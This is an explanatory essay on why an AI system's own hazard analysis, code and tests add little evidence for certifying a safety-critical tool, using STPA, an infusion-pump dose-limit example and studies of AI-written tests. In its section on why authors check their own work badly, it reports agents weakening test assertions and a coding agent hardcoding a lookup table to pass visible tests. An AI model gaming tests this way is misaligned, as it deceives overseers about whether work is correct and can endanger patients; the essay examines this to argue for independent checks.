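# Why an AI system cannot certify the safety of a tool it built

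## What certifies a safety-critical tool

A safety-critical tool is software or equipment whose failure can injure or kill people, or that people rely on to prevent such failures. Examples include the controller of an aircraft's brakes and a program that engineers use to search that controller for dangers. Before such a tool goes into service, someone has to decide that it is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Certification is the formal version of that decision. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. They explain that hazards lie in a machine's surroundings, so nobody can judge whether the machine is safe without considering those surroundings.

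*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the usual target for computer-controlled systems of this kind as less than one failure in a billion demands, a rate too low for testing alone to establish. Assessors therefore also need a chain of documents that explains how the tool works, what harm it could do and what prevents that harm.

### From a need to a decision

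*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) uses the example of a controller that opens and closes train doors. The table extends this example to the whole chain.

| Link | What it takes in | What the next links rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Passengers, platforms, emergencies | People must get on and off without injury |
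| Requirement | The need | The doors open at platforms and stay shut between them |
| Hazard analysis | The requirement and a description of the surroundings | A list of dangerous situations, such as doors opening on a moving train |
| Safety constraint | The list of dangerous situations | The controller must not give the open command while the train is moving |
| Code | The requirement and the constraints | A program that checks for motion before it opens the doors |
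| Tests | The constraints and the running code | A record that the program refused to open the doors at speed |
| Safety case | Everything above | A written argument, with its evidence, that the doors are safe enough for this train on this line |
| Assessor's decision | The safety case | Permission to run the train, or a refusal |

The people responsible for each step largely trust the earlier ones. A tester checking the constraint that the doors stay shut at speed has no particular reason to ask whether passengers face another danger that nobody listed.

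Real projects return to earlier steps more often than a table can show. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers add a fire suppression system to protect an electronics bay. That system can itself fail in dangerous ways, so the engineers have to start the hazard analysis again. Programmers who find a hazardous circumstance refer it back to the systems engineers. The safety case, which Bloomfield and Rushby call an assurance case, comes last and gives outsiders something definite to challenge.

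### The four steps of STPA

Every later link depends on the hazard analysis to identify what can go wrong. One widely discussed method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lays out in four steps.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses that the people concerned will not accept. On the train, someone could fall out, a closing door could hit someone, or passengers could be unable to escape in an emergency. From the losses they derive hazards, meaning states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. The train has three: the doors close on a person in the doorway; the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform; nobody can get out in an emergency.
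2. **Model the control structure.** This is a diagram of who commands what, and which signals come back. The door controller can start or stop the opening or closing of the doors. To do so safely it needs to know whether the train is moving, whether it stands at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether the doorway is clear.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Withholding the open command during an evacuation is unsafe, and so is giving it at speed. Turning each finding round produces a safety constraint, such as the one in the table.
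4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analysts ask why an unsafe command might occur. The controller might close the doors on a passenger because its data show a clear doorway, and its data might be wrong because a sensor failed, because a signal came late, or because the designers never included a sensor there.

The last step of STPA depends heavily on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

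The third step is much more mechanical. Thomas writes a hazardous control action as four items $(S, T, CA, C)$: the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command itself, and the context. Given the variables (moving or stopped, emergency or none, at a platform or not), a program can list every combination. It can also derive requirements. Let $HP$ be true where giving a command causes a hazard $H$, let $HNP$ be true where withholding it does, and let $R$ be true where the controller must give it. Then a safe set of requirements has to satisfy

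$$HP(H,S,CA,C) \Rightarrow \neg R(S,CA,C), \qquad HNP(H,S,CA,C) \Rightarrow R(S,CA,C).$$

If giving and withholding the same command are both hazardous in the same context, no $R$ satisfies both conditions, and the program can flag the contradiction for the engineers.

The program cannot fill in the column headed "hazardous?". Thomas leaves that to an engineering team, which works from its knowledge of the physics and of the wider system. His table, for example, marks opening the doors of a moving train as hazardous even in an emergency, on the assumption, given in a footnote, that passengers can escape into the next car. The answer might be different on a train without connecting doors, but the formulas would not reveal that, because they only detect entries that contradict each other. A wrong entry that is consistent with the rest ends up in the requirements.

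Two older methods remain common. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as a burst hot-water tank, and works down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each component can fail and works up to the effects on the system. Both methods deal with component failures, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which every part worked as specified. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA found everything the traditional methods found, and more, in every comparison made. They are leading proponents of STPA, so readers may want to discount that claim somewhat, but the accidents they describe show that accidents can happen without a component failure.

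### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

One of those accidents shows the difference between verification and validation, which people often use interchangeably. Verification is checking that a product meets its written specification, while validation is checking that the specification and the product meet the real need.

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so designers have the software block them until the aircraft is on the ground. The software infers this from signs such as weight on the wheels and how fast they spin. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels skimmed over the water and those signs did not appear. The pilots could not engage the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. The software met its requirement, so it would pass verification, but it would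 fail validation because it blocked the reversers when the pilots needed them.

A test suite would probably not have helped. Every test needs a test oracle, a way to determine the right output. This is usually an assertion, a line in the test that specifies the expected result. Suppose a tester had written an assertion for this software from its requirement that the reversers stay locked when the wheels have no weight on them and are not spinning. The software would have passed this test with the same behaviour that put the aircraft into the hill.

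Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies on fairly elementary techniques (code review, static analysis, testing). They attribute all of the accidents to failures in requirements validation, and through it to the links further up. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Thomas likewise traces most software-related accidents to flawed requirements. Verification in aviation is slow, expensive and partly independent, so the industry's record is weak grounds for assuming that verification of AI-written code will go equally well. It is better evidence that the difficulty lies in the requirements even when verification works.

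### One author for the analysis, the code and the tests

If one AI system writes the hazard analysis, the code and the tests, all three may rest on the same reading of the requirement. If that reading is wrong, the tests can still pass and the code can still respect every constraint in the analysis. A developer who puts this agreement into the safety case as evidence has not shown that the reading is right.

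Software writers have made much the same point several times in 2026. *Spec, Code, Tests, One Author* (2026), a blog post, starts from the usual defence of testing, which is that the programmer and the tester understand the requirement slightly differently, and bugs turn up where their understandings differ. It argues that when one author does both jobs, a passing test suite is evidence of consistency but no longer of correctness. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) finds the same circularity at the software company StrongDM, where an AI judge helps decide whether AI-written code works. In the trade press, Wheeler's *AI can’t mark its own homework* describes a "closed loop of confidence". Wheeler runs a firm that sells testing products and has an interest in the conclusion, though the argument does not depend on that interest.

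Safety engineers have approached the problem through hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers now use language models to draft losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints for all kinds of equipment, but never analyse the drafting tool itself. The paper's remedy is a tool that runs STPA on its own design and derives rules from the result. The tool logs every call to the model, records which version produced what, creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and blocks the PDF report while its checks show errors, unless an engineer gives a written reason. These are sensible controls on the process, but the model still fills in the slots, and the automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. An analysis based on a misunderstanding could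 pass these checks if it were clearly worded and fully linked.

AI systems already analyse hazards, write code and test it, though they are further into regulated work in some of these jobs than in others. Tetteh and colleagues review the literature on hazard analysis. In one study, nearly all software teams admitted to shipping AI-generated code, and the study found that verification had not kept pace (Cawley, 2026, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*). Coding agents now write tests, run them and revise the code until it passes, as Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* describes. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes a single automotive toolchain for architecture, code, test cases and reviews, with conventional measures such as static analysis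 to check the output. *Culture Clashes*, an engineering paper on language models across the whole safety-critical lifecycle, expects substantial benefits from them as support tools and warns against both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) doubts that code from a language model could satisfy the existing rules. As far as he knows, none of the main standards for avionics, road vehicles and industrial plant provides for such code. The industrial standard alone has over 50 documentation requirements, and a model's statement that it had met them would convince nobody. His objection holds for a project that must satisfy such a standard and a careful assessor. It is less reassuring about the tools used to develop the product, or about documents that an AI system drafted and a person signed.

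There is also a serious case for trusting the checks and leaving the code unread. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses a July 2026 statement by Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, that he no longer reads the code his agents write. He instead relies on unit tests, coverage measures, mutation testing (planting small faults to see whether the tests detect them) and other constraints. Martin has since retreated from part of this position. Seemann first asked how anyone could then know that the code is correct, but then reasoned that reading code never guaranteed this either, which seems fair. Having one author for everything is a problem because the tests' expected results then come from the same source as the code. Extensive tests can be strong evidence, even for code no human has read, if their expected results come from somewhere other than the code's author.

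### Why an author checks its own work badly

The warnings above run together three reasons for distrusting self-checks. They call for different remedies.

Wheeler notes that builders' deep familiarity with a system makes its assumptions harder to challenge. An AI system that writes tests while looking at its finished code has a similar problem, because it can take the expected results from the code instead of the requirement. A new session given only the requirement would avoid this particular problem.

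**A fresh session does not fill the gaps in a model's knowledge.** If a model does not connect wet runways with wheels that fail to spin, it may leave the case out of the analysis, the code and the tests, even if someone carefully separates the three tasks. A checker with different knowledge helps. Stanford Law School makes this point about human testers, who bring different assumptions and make different mistakes. Wheeler suspects that a second model with similar training data would often repeat the omission, but gives no measurements.

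**The author may gain from a pass.** This problem can arise even without a misunderstanding. According to Stanford Law School, an agent told to maximise a test score will do so whether or not the software works. An agent that can edit the tests may weaken an assertion. Republic World recounts an extreme case from SpecBench, a 2026 study of coding agents on 30 systems-level programming tasks. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the outputs needed to pass the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the tests that the researchers had held back.

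## How one misreading reaches the code, the tests and the hazard analysis

Patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pumps give opioid painkillers through a drip when the patient presses a button. Too little leaves the patient in pain and too much can stop their breathing, so the pump needs a limit. UCSF's *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, a guide for clinicians, lists a one-hour maximum dose among the pump's settings. This maximum includes the doses the patient requests, the continuous background flow and any extra doses from a nurse. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* states that the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps of all types from 2005 through 2009, and that manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Those figures cover failures of every kind, so they do not measure how often software was to blame.

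A shared misreading occurs when the same misunderstanding of a requirement appears in several artifacts that are meant to check each other. A dose limit provides a simple example.

### The clock-hour pump

In this hypothetical example, a pump must give no more than 4 mg in any 60 minutes. One AI system writes the code, the tests and the hazard analysis, and it misreads the requirement as 4 mg per clock hour, with the allowance resetting at 13:00, 14:00 and so on.

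The AI system's code keeps a counter of the drug given, refuses any dose that would take the counter above 4 mg, and resets it to zero on the hour. Its test gives 4 mg at 13:10 and asserts that the pump must allow a dose at 14:00, but the true rule forbids that dose because only 50 minutes have passed. Its hazard analysis lists "counter fails to reset on the hour" as the hazard, since a pump with a stuck counter would go on refusing doses to a patient in pain. From this hazard it derives the safety constraint that the counter must reset at the start of every hour.

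The code passes the test and meets the constraint, but a patient can still get 4 mg at 13:55 and another 4 mg at 14:00, which is twice the limit within five minutes.

The two rules are easy to compare in symbols. Suppose the pump gives $d_i$ milligrams at minute $t_i$ after midnight. The true rule requires, at every moment $t$,

$$\sum_{t-60\,<\,t_i\,\le\,t} d_i \le 4,$$

while the AI's rule requires, for every whole hour $k$,

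$$\sum_{60k\,\le\,t_i\,<\,60(k+1)} d_i \le 4.$$

A clock hour is itself a 60-minute period, so any schedule of doses that satisfies the true rule also satisfies the AI's rule. The pump therefore never refuses a dose that the true rule would allow, and nurses would have no unexpected refusals to report. Its only mistakes are overdoses, up to a total of 8 mg in 60 minutes, because a 60-minute period can overlap two clock hours.

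A capable model would probably get a sentence this plain right, but real documents are often less plain. The phrase "one-hour maximum dose" doesn't specify which hour it means. Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) describes a mock pump as a realistic example for researchers. It limits the drug "infused over a period of time" and assigns the limit to a component called the "Max Drug Per Hour Thread". Only the component's description, which refers to the previous hour, shows that the window moves.

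Models also misread requirements that are clear. *Are They All Good?* (2025), a study of the reasoning that models write out before they produce code, has a separate category for this. In one example, the model overlooked a requirement that existing file patterns stay unchanged. *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write a Snake game five times each. Each model had the same pass rate in all five runs, and both consistently failed some requirements, including ones about timed events. These models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to how often current ones fail, but it suggests that asking the same model again may produce the same failure.

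### What would have exposed the fault

| Artifact | What the AI wrote | What would have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A counter that returns to zero on the hour | A list of doses with their times, and a sum over the last 60 minutes |
| Test | 4 mg at 13:10, then an assertion that the pump must allow a dose at 14:00 | 4 mg at 13:55, then an assertion that the pump must refuse a dose at 14:00 |
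| Hazard analysis | "Counter fails to reset on the hour" | "Pump gives a dose that takes the total for the last 60 minutes above 4 mg" |

Any single entry from the right-hand column would have put the artifacts in conflict, and someone would have had to ask which was right.

The hazard analysis entry is the hardest for the AI to find, given where it starts. In STPA, the analyst identifies the contexts in which a command is unsafe, and the AI would describe those contexts using the counter, the variable in its own design. At 14:00 the counter is at zero, so the AI would class that moment as "counter below the limit", where giving a dose looks safe. Thomas's procedure lists every combination of the variables the analyst supplies, but it does not add missing ones. An analyst who started from the loss, a patient who stops breathing, would more likely ask how much drug is still in the patient's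 body, which does not drop to zero on the hour.

A fuller analysis would surely mention overdose too, but that may not help much. If the entry were "pump exceeds the hourly limit", a reviewer thinking of the true rule would agree with it, and the AI could still use the same words for its clock-hour rule.

The tests differ in how much they can reveal:

| Test | Clock-hour pump | Correct pump |
|---|---|---|
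| 4 mg at 13:10, must refuse at 13:30 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 mg at 13:10, must allow at 14:15 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 mg at 13:10, must allow at 14:00 | Passes | Fails |
| 4 mg at 13:55, must refuse at 14:00 | Fails | Passes |

The tests that end at 13:30 and 14:15 are reasonable, but they give the same result for both pumps. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of automated program repair, describes AI-written tests with the same weakness. Some never run the faulty lines, and others contain an assertion that both the buggy and the repaired program satisfy.

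The AI's own test, which requires a dose at 14:00, is fault-enforcing, meaning that it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. This makes it actively harmful, because an engineer who repaired the pump would see the test fail and might well conclude that the repair was wrong. The test that starts at 13:55 is fault-revealing, since it fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code.

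Ordinary inputs can trigger the fault. If a program picked the time of a 4 mg dose at random, and then a random gap of less than an hour before the next request, about half of its tests would cross an hour boundary, and the pump would wrongly give the second dose in all of those. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault when the program's output differs from that of a correct program, and it detects the fault only if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. The AI's test triggers the clock-hour fault but doesn't detect it, because the test accepts the wrong output as correct.

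### Why the traceability table looks perfect

Safety engineers commonly keep a traceability table, which links each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check it and the hazards it controls. An auditor uses the table to look for gaps, such as a requirement without a test or a hazard without a constraint. The pump's table has no gaps. The dose limit has a function, the function has a passing test, and the hazard has a constraint that the same test confirms. The table does not record how each artifact defines an hour, and comparing the artifacts would not reveal the error because they all use the same wrong definition. Even a formal proof that the code implements the clock-hour rule would succeed without exposing the error.

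In the requirements for Kansas State University's mock pump, a gap survived careful tracing by people. The requirements cite the situations they are meant to handle. Two of them cite "Maximum Safe Dose", in which the pump should slow to a minimal flow once the patient has received the maximum for the period. One covers doses that the patient requests and the other covers doses that a clinician requests, so the table has no blank cell there. But Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) found in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* that the pump could still give an overdose, because no requirement covered the continuous background flow.

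The overdose happens because the pump checks each dose request against the total delivered over a moving window. Shortly after the pump starts, that window includes time before the start, when no drug flowed, so the pump allows more doses. As this empty time drops out of the window, drug from the background flow takes its place and the total climbs past the limit. Vašíček and colleagues translated the requirements by hand into a logical model and tried three dose requests on it. With one set of times, the pump refused the third dose and stayed within the limit, but when the same requests came closer to the start, the patient got too much. They remark that, as in ordinary testing, they had to be "lucky" to pick times that revealed this. They then used a solver to search for dose limits under which an overdose could occur. The specification's writers confirmed that the omission was unintentional.

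That fault was an omission by people, not a misreading by an AI, but how it was found is relevant here. Vašíček and colleagues could compare the description of "Maximum Safe Dose" with the requirements, which did not cover everything it called for. They also found a cruder mismatch, in which one part of the document specified an alarm after 10 seconds of excessive flow during a patient's dose and another part specified it after a minute. Inconsistencies like these give a reviewer something to find, but an AI that wrote both parts from one understanding might have put the same wrong figure in each.

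### Slips and misreadings

An AI's tests of its own code do catch many faults. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) uses "error" for any departure of a program's state from what the programmer had intended, which is a good definition of a slip. Suppose the AI meant the counter to include a nurse's extra doses but left out the line that adds them. It then writes a test in which a nurse gives 2 mg at 13:10, the patient asks for 4 mg at 13:20, and the pump should refuse. The pump gives the dose, the test fails, and the AI finds the missing line. The test works because the AI's intention was right and only the code departed from it.

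A misreading is a fault in the intention itself. The clock-hour pump contains no error in Bertolino and Strigini's sense, because the counter always holds the value its author intended. The pump is faulty only when compared with the true requirement. A test that takes its expected result from the author's intention will repeat the misreading.

An AI system's tests of its own code catch slips only if it works out the expected results independently of that code. If it takes them from the code, the tests repeat the slips. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written after faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone.

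### How much a pass adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a pass should raise an assessor's confidence:

$$\text{odds of correctness after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass if correct})}{P(\text{pass if faulty})}.$$

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a program is correct, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a correct program always passes the tests. If the suite catches 80% of faults, a faulty program passes 20% of the time. A correct program is then 5 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (1/0.2), so a pass raises the odds to 45 to 1 and confidence to about 97.8%. If the suite catches no faults, both are equally likely to pass and confidence stays at 90%.

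More tests of the same kind do not change this. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a faulty program gives a wrong output on a randomly chosen input, and let $c$ be what Bertolino and Strigini call the coverage of the oracle, the probability that it rejects a wrong output. A faulty program then passes $T$ independent tests with probability

$$(1-\theta c)^T.$$

A program that fails on one input in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests if the oracle is perfect. If the oracle shares the misreading that caused the fault, $c$ is zero and the program will pass any number of tests. Bertolino and Strigini note that most authors assume a perfect oracle, and consider this reasonable when a person examines every result of a fairly short run of tests. But a person with the wrong rule in mind would also approve the 14:00 dose.

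In practice an assessor has to consider both slips and misreadings. Suppose, for illustration, that the 10% doubt is split equally between them, and that the AI's own suite catches 80% of slips and no misreadings. The suite then passes 60% of faulty programs, and a pass raises confidence from 90% to 93.75%. Even a suite that caught every slip could only raise it to about 94.7%, because the chance of a misreading would remain.

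The assumption that a correct program always passes is optimistic. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models asked to judge code against its description often reject correct code, and *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* describes AI-written tests that fail on correctly repaired programs because the tests are wrong. If a correct program passed only half the time, the suite that catches 80% of faults would raise confidence to about 95.7% instead of 97.8%. A coding agent can also keep revising the code and the tests until the tests pass. This makes a pass likely whether or not the program is correct, and moves the ratio back towards 1.

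The same idea has a place in the theory of safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and that merely fitting the claim is not enough. With $L$ for the ratio of the two pass probabilities in Bayes' rule, one measure that they discuss comes out as

$$\frac{L-1}{L+1}.$$

It is about 0.67 when the suite that catches 80% of faults passes, and zero when the suite that catches none passes. Bloomfield and Rushby's own example is a test oracle that engineers had validated extensively against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, and nothing more is known about the changes, they call the old validation "of no value", because it would look just as good whether or not the oracle suited the new requirements.

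An assessor can learn more from the pump's tests by inspecting them. To someone who sees only that the suite passed, a pass is equally likely under the right reading of the rule and the wrong one. An assessor who knows the true rule and inspects the 14:00 test can see that a correct pump would fail it. For that assessor, the measure is −1, and the pass proves that the pump is faulty. The assessor must have learned the rule from a source other than the AI's artifacts.

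An assessor can also easily count the same evidence twice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's framework to advanced AI systems, explains that a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more it differs from the first. If the assessor treats the pump's tests and its hazard analysis as separate checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds rise from 9 to 1 (90%) to 225 to 1 (about 99.6%). But if the only faults in question are misreadings that both artifacts share, the correct figure is still 90%. For checks that fail together only some of the time, the correct figure is between the two.

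### "Cannot validate" and "adds little evidence"

An AI system may sometimes catch its own misreading, so the pump example does not show that it cannot validate its own work at all. A ratio of exactly 1 requires the misreading to reach every artifact every time, and a model may be less consistent than that. It might write the counter for clock hours but describe the limit correctly when asked what a high dose does to a patient. The artifacts would then disagree, and the AI could find the mistake. If a suite repeated the misreading nine times in ten and caught it otherwise, a pass would raise confidence only from 90% to about 90.9%, even if misreadings were the only possible fault. Self-checks also remain evidence against slips, and a failed self-check is always worth investigating.

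The weaker claim, that a passing self-check adds little evidence about misreadings, follows from the argument. Wheeler comes close to it when he writes that AI "cannot be the sole judge of its own work". Part of the strong claim also holds. When all the artifacts share a misreading, everything passes, just as it would if the reading were right. Neither the AI nor an assessor can tell the two cases apart from the results alone.

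The remaining doubt may be tolerable in ordinary software, since users will complain and someone will fix the program. But the usual target for safety-critical systems is less than one failure in a billion demands. A 5% chance that the pump has the wrong dose limit is far too large to meet that target, and the AI's own tests can barely reduce it.

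## Tests that assert the fault they should catch

The pump's 14:00 test is hypothetical, but AI systems do write tests like it. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, show what GitHub Copilot wrote for a small function that should add two numbers but also adds a stray 1:

```python
def find_sum(a, b):
    return a + b + 1
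```

Copilot's tests included these lines:

```python
self.assertEqual(find_sum(1, 2), 4)
self.assertEqual(find_sum(0, 0), 1)
self.assertEqual(find_sum(100, 200), 301)
```

Every line passes but would fail if someone removed the stray 1. Copilot seems to have taken the expected results from the code. But the function came without a description, so its name was the only clue to what it should do. A fairer trial would also give the model a written requirement.

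### Before and after the code

Konstantinou and colleagues ran such a trial with five models, all small or well behind the strongest systems now available, and three collections of Python exercises with 164, 974 and 1,140 tasks. Each task has a written description, a correct reference program and a set of reference tests.

Each model wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers ran the programs on the reference tests, kept a selection of the faulty ones, and asked the models for tests under several conditions. Sometimes the model got only the task description, in a new session. Sometimes it got the faulty program, with or without the description. The researchers also imitated an ordinary coding session, in which a user asked for tests after the request and the faulty program had already appeared in the conversation, as if the model had just written the program.

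Detection fell from about 25% to about 14% when the model had seen the faulty code. The table shows how many percentage points detection fell for each model, compared with tests written from the description alone.

| Model | Description and faulty program together | Ordinary coding session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
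| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

All of these losses are statistically significant. Some of the paper's averages are about a point off those calculated from its per-model figures, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Once a model had the faulty program, the description made little difference. Tests written from the program alone found 1.9 points fewer faults than tests written from the program and description together, a gap that could be due to chance.

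Better prompting did not solve the problem. The researchers had the models summarise the code before testing it, reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), or question and correct their own draft tests. In every combination of model and prompt, the tests found at least 7.6 points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

The usual measures of test quality would not have revealed the problem. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was between 95% and 99% in almost every condition. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 97.3% with the description alone and 97.4% in the coding session. When the same model reviewed its own drafts, it produced 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they caught fewer faults.

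The difference probably lies in the assertions. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than tests written with the code in view, yet detected more. Many of the tests written with the code in view must have run the faulty behaviour and asserted the wrong result. Konstantinou and colleagues tentatively draw a similar conclusion, since they did not grade the assertions directly.

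They also deliberately weakened the task descriptions in one of the three collections, and tests written from these still found 10.6 to 14 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. That result may not carry over to a dose limit, because a model cannot guess which hour a hospital means by "one-hour maximum dose", whereas it can probably infer the purpose of a short programming exercise from a vague sentence.

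### The faults that a fresh session also missed

Even without seeing the code, the models missed about 75% of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose hard ones. They dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. Where a task still had several faulty programs, they kept only the one that failed the fewest tests. The 25% detection rate therefore applies to faults that show up on few inputs, and the rate for all the faults a model makes would be higher. For a safety-critical tool, the hard faults are the relevant ones, because ordinary testing removes most of the easy ones before an assessor gets involved.

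A fresh session could miss such a fault because no test used an input that exposed it, because the assertion was wrong for an unrelated reason, or because the model misread the description the same way twice. The experiment does not separate these causes. The sample leans towards tasks that the models find difficult, since it includes a task only if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts. But a model that wrote nine correct programs and one faulty one presumably understood the task and made a slip. Comparing the ten programs would help, since a misreading would be the more likely explanation if all ten gave the same wrong output.

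Whatever the cause, starting a new session gained only about 11 points on these faults.

### Tests for real projects

The exercises are short, and each has a description that someone wrote for the purpose. Large projects often have little in writing beyond the code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied three large projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). A regression test records how software behaves now and fails if a later change breaks that behaviour. If the software is already wrong, the test may record the wrong behaviour.

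The researchers took 145 of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that the developers had accepted. They then worked in five steps.

1. They planted 60,780 small faults in and around the changed code, such as a reversed comparison or an altered constant.
2. They discarded every fault that the project's existing tests caught, and those that they could not test properly.
3. They showed a model the correct and the faulty version of each function and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. They kept only the faults for which it succeeded.
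4. For each of these faults, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the change, the faulty code from after it, and the difference between the two. It wrote a test for the changed lines, with up to six rounds of revision.
5. They ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code, which gave four classes.

| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
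|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The paper describes these percentages sometimes as shares of tests and sometimes as shares of faults. Both are correct, because the percentages are out of 16,416 pairs, each made up of one fault and the test generated for it. They are not shares of the 60,780 planted faults, most of which dropped out in the second and third steps.

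There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one. The exact shares are uncertain, especially for SciPy, where the 95% interval for fault-enforcing tests is 8.4% to 26.2%. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that this call must raise an error. A person reading the test might well question that design, but the test can pass without anyone reading it. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error of some kind.

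A model had exposed every one of these faults when it could see the correct function. Without the correct function, the generated tests exposed fewer than one in twenty. The tests seem to have missed faults mostly because the model didn't know the right behaviour, and only partly because it lacked skill in writing tests. The model had no written requirement that could have supplied this knowledge, so the experiment only measures what happens when the code is the sole guide to correct behaviour. An AI system with a requirement is in a better position, even though it might misread the requirement.

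The faults were artificial, and Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the ones the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. Tests may therefore reveal an even smaller share of real faults. The researchers used only one model, and a stronger one might be better at noticing that something looks wrong.

### How long the wrong tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through each project's later history. At each subsequent pull request, they planted the same fault again and reran the test on both the faulty and the correct code. After up to 49 pull requests, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Almost all the others left the study because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault.

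The projects' own tests sometimes did better. In SciPy, a test written by the developers later caught the fault in 36% of cases, compared with only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

The simulation shows that ordinary development rarely corrects a wrong test by accident. It does not show how long a real fault would last, because nobody was looking for the fault and the researchers put it back each time. In a deliberately harsh variant, Charoosaei and colleagues let up to 24 faults accumulate in one codebase, and between 83% and 92% of them still had a test enforcing them at the end. An assessor could easily mistake months of passes from such a suite for a good track record.

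### Tools that keep only passing tests

Part of the imbalance in the table arises because many test-generating tools run each new test on the current code, keep it if it passes, and repair or discard it if it fails. If the code is faulty, any test that passes is either weak or fault-enforcing. A fault-revealing test fails by definition, so the tool discards it or revises it until it passes.

Charoosaei and colleagues used the same rule for their six rounds of revision. Their table includes fault-revealing tests only because they kept the last attempt when the rounds ran out. An ordinary tool would have deleted it. They acknowledge that the rule accounts for some of the gap and suggest that later studies try generating tests without it.

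The rule makes some sense, because for each failing test in the experiment that revealed a fault, six to eight were invalid. A developer who investigated every failure would spend most of the time on false alarms. That may be a poor use of time for a website, but for an infusion pump, finding one real fault in every seven to nine investigations seems worth the effort.

In 2024, Mathews and Nagappan measured the effect of keeping only passing tests, using 287 faulty programs that students wrote for four exercises. Copilot at that time returned every test it wrote, while two other tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, discarded tests that failed.

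| Tool | Delivered suites that revealed the fault | Delivered suites that enforced it | Discarded suites that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 194 of 287 | 12 of 287 | None |
| CoverAgent | None | 171 of 287 | 470 |
| CoverUp | None | 62 of 91 | 400 |

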